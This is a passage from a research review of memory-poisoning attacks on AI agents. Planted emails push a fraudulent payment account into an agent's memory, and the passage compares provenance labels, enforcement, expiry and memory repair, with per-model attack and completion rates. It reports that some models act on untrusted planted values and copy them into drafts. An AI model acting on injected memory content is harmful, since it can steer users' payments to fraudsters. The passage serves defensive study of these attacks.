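Without labels, most of the variation came from what the models saved. Llama saved everything. The other five saved something from 12% of the documents that gave blunt commands, such as an order to ignore an earlier setting, but from 53% of those that plainly stated a new value. A short, polite email about account B is therefore more likely to be saved to memory than an aggressive one.

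Visible labels worked well when the model had a trusted alternative. In all 990 cases where a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it chose the trusted one. The models differed when they had only untrusted memory. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used it (0 of 566 cases), while Terra used it in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349.

With enforcement, attacks succeeded only on Llama, at a rate of 4.7%, and only when the simulated user approved a confirmation request. Llama proposed the planted value every time, so the user saw many more of these requests. When the user approved half of them, the rate rose to 15.3% for Llama and 4.0% for Terra. When the user never approved a planted value, no attack succeeded on any model. The simulation leaves out approval fatigue, and a real user might check account B against the same fraudulent email.

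These results help explain why earlier studies reached different results on visible labels. Zhan and colleagues found that structured labels cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 50.3% to 5.8%, or to 2.7% when the memory's text also described its source. For GPT-5.4 mini, one of the seven models tested, the rate was still 33.1% with labels alone and 13.4% with both. Xu and colleagues tested small open models and found that source descriptions in the memory's text barely helped, with attacks succeeding 97% to 100% of the time on synthetic tasks. Motwani attributes the difference to the models, but the form of the label probably matters too, because describing the source in prose without a structured label only reduced the rate to 40.5% in Zhan and colleagues' test.

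Enforcement added little protection for the models that already respected labels. Motwani still recommends it, because a company can't know in advance how a model will treat labels, and an update can change the model's behaviour.

The planted texts were fixed templates, not adaptive attacks, so the rates for no labels and visible labels are probably too low. Rewording an email wouldn't get around the enforced rules, but it might make the user more likely to approve a bad confirmation. The workload was also simpler than real memory because the runtime found entries by exact topic rather than by similarity.

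Enforcement covers only actions, so an untrusted account number can still appear in a draft. With labels visible, Sonnet put untrusted values into 74 of 156 drafts, and Terra did so in 107 of 114. If the user copies account B's number from a draft payment sheet into a new request, the runtime will treat the number as the user's own input.

### The price of enforcement

Motwani repeated the test without planted items to measure how much enforcement disrupts normal use. The middle columns give the percentage of requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user. The last three columns show what happened to the rest under enforcement.

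| Model | No labels | Visible labels | Enforced labels | Correct after confirmation | Model asked the user | Detail missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 86 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 75 | 86 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95 | 82 | 86 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98 | 90 | 86 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 70 | 86 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89 | 75 | 86 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

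All six models ended at 86% because of how Motwani built the workload. Each of the 15 legitimate outside details required one exchange with the user, the first time an action depended on it, so about 14% of the 105 requests needed an exchange. After that, the agent remembered the detail as the user's own. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside details an agent uses, not on how often it uses them. If the same 15 details served 1,050 requests, only 1.4% of requests would need an exchange.

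That calculation assumes that facts don't change, which was true in this workload. In the supplier example, if the email about account B is genuine, the rule that the user's word outranks everything else makes the agent keep paying the old account until somebody corrects it. Legitimate outside facts never contradicted the user in Motwani's study, so it doesn't measure this kind of error. The simulated user also always knew the right answer, which a real user may not.

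Deleting doubtful memories does much more harm than asking the user about them. Cerruti and colleagues tested a filter that kept a permission only if all of its cited sources had the authority to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague who lacked that authority. The agents in the test couldn't ask a user to restore the deleted permissions.

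The filter also left some false permissions in place, because a record can cite the right person and still have the wrong scope or date. If the user authorises account A for invoices under a certain amount and later lowers the limit, an entry with the old limit is still correctly labelled as the user's, and the provenance label doesn't show that it is out of date.

Users could also share the work of confirming facts. In PerMIT, once enough users have confirmed an entry, others can use it without another check. Jiang and colleagues prove that the risk of accepting a poisoned entry falls as the community grows, under assumptions that include a limit on how many identities an attacker controls. In a test with up to 90 automated agents, no direct injection reached the memory shared between users. This approach suits facts that many people need, such as how a telecoms system behaves, better than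 facts specific to one company, such as its arrangements with a supplier.

### Merging and expiry

When the runtime merges account B with the user's entry, it must assign the result a trust level. Motwani's visible-label condition used the lowest trust level among the merged parts. This is a cautious choice that guards against laundering untrusted content, but it also made the user's own instruction untrusted.

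Merging trusted and untrusted memory entries led cautious models to ask for the same detail repeatedly. A model would ask for the supplier's account, and the runtime would save the user's answer as trusted. At the next consolidation, the runtime merged the answer with an old untrusted entry, so the model asked again. For Gemini, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user concerned a detail the user had already supplied. As a result, cautious models completed fewer requests with visible labels alone than with enforcement, which kept trusted and untrusted entries apart. Under enforcement, the user never had to supply the same detail twice.

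Zhan and colleagues tested a more extreme version, in which each memory received the least permissive label of any source in the conversation, whether or not that source had contributed to it. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but authorised ones also fell to 5.1%, from about 54% with accurate labels. When a model instead identified the message behind each memory and the system derived the label from that message, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero in 350 cases, and the completion rate for authorised tasks barely changed (39.7% to 40.0%). Because this method relies on a model to identify the source, an attacker might be able to mislead it in a way that wouldn't work on labels based on the channel.

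Untrusted entries in Motwani's study also expired after 20 sessions. This limits how long a planted account number remains available for use on an invoice, but it also removes genuine account numbers. With no attacker, Sonnet, Gemini and Llama always had the details they needed when memory had no labels, but lacked a detail for 1% to 4% of requests when labels were enforced. Confirmation keeps a useful fact from expiring, but only if a request needs the fact before it expires.

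### Repairing a poisoned memory

If the company discovers that the email was fraudulent and deletes it, the agent's note and the merged entry stay unchanged. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item. None of the saved items remained when they had labels, but 67% to 93% remained without labels, depending on the model, because the agent's notes had no link to the documents.

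Motwani didn't measure how much legitimate memory was lost in the process. The labels covered whole sessions, so withdrawing the fraudulent email would also remove an accurate delivery date the agent had noted in the same session. Finer lineage like MemLineage's could preserve the date, if its weights were right. A runtime that treats a confirmed value as the user's own also has to keep the value's link to the email. Otherwise, if the user had approved account B by mistake, withdrawing the email would leave account B in place.

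An agent that has to clean its memory without such links often removes too much. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted malicious memories in 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system, then asked each agent to repair its memory. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they did this while keeping all the legitimate memories in only 56.1% of cases.

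None of the four memory systems tested was reliably better than the others. A-MEM had both the highest repair rate (93.3%, with OpenClaw and GPT-5.5) and the lowest (21.2%, with Hermes and DeepSeek V4 Pro). A system that was good at repair also wasn't necessarily good at resisting attacks. Switching OpenClaw with DeepSeek from its built-in memory to A-MEM raised successful repairs from 46.3% to 87.6%, but reduced successful attacks only from 59.0% to 56.5%.

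The runtime can also rebuild memory from the original conversations, if it has kept them. Cerruti and colleagues rebuilt structured memory at regular intervals, which cut unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% and slightly increased legitimate ones. Rebuilding used up to three times as many input tokens for writing memory, and the benefit could disappear quickly. In one small test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% just after a rebuild and 48.1% after two ordinary updates. The conversation histories contained honest mistakes, not attacks. After a fraud, the runtime would also have to leave the supplier's email out of the rebuild, or the agent could save account B again.
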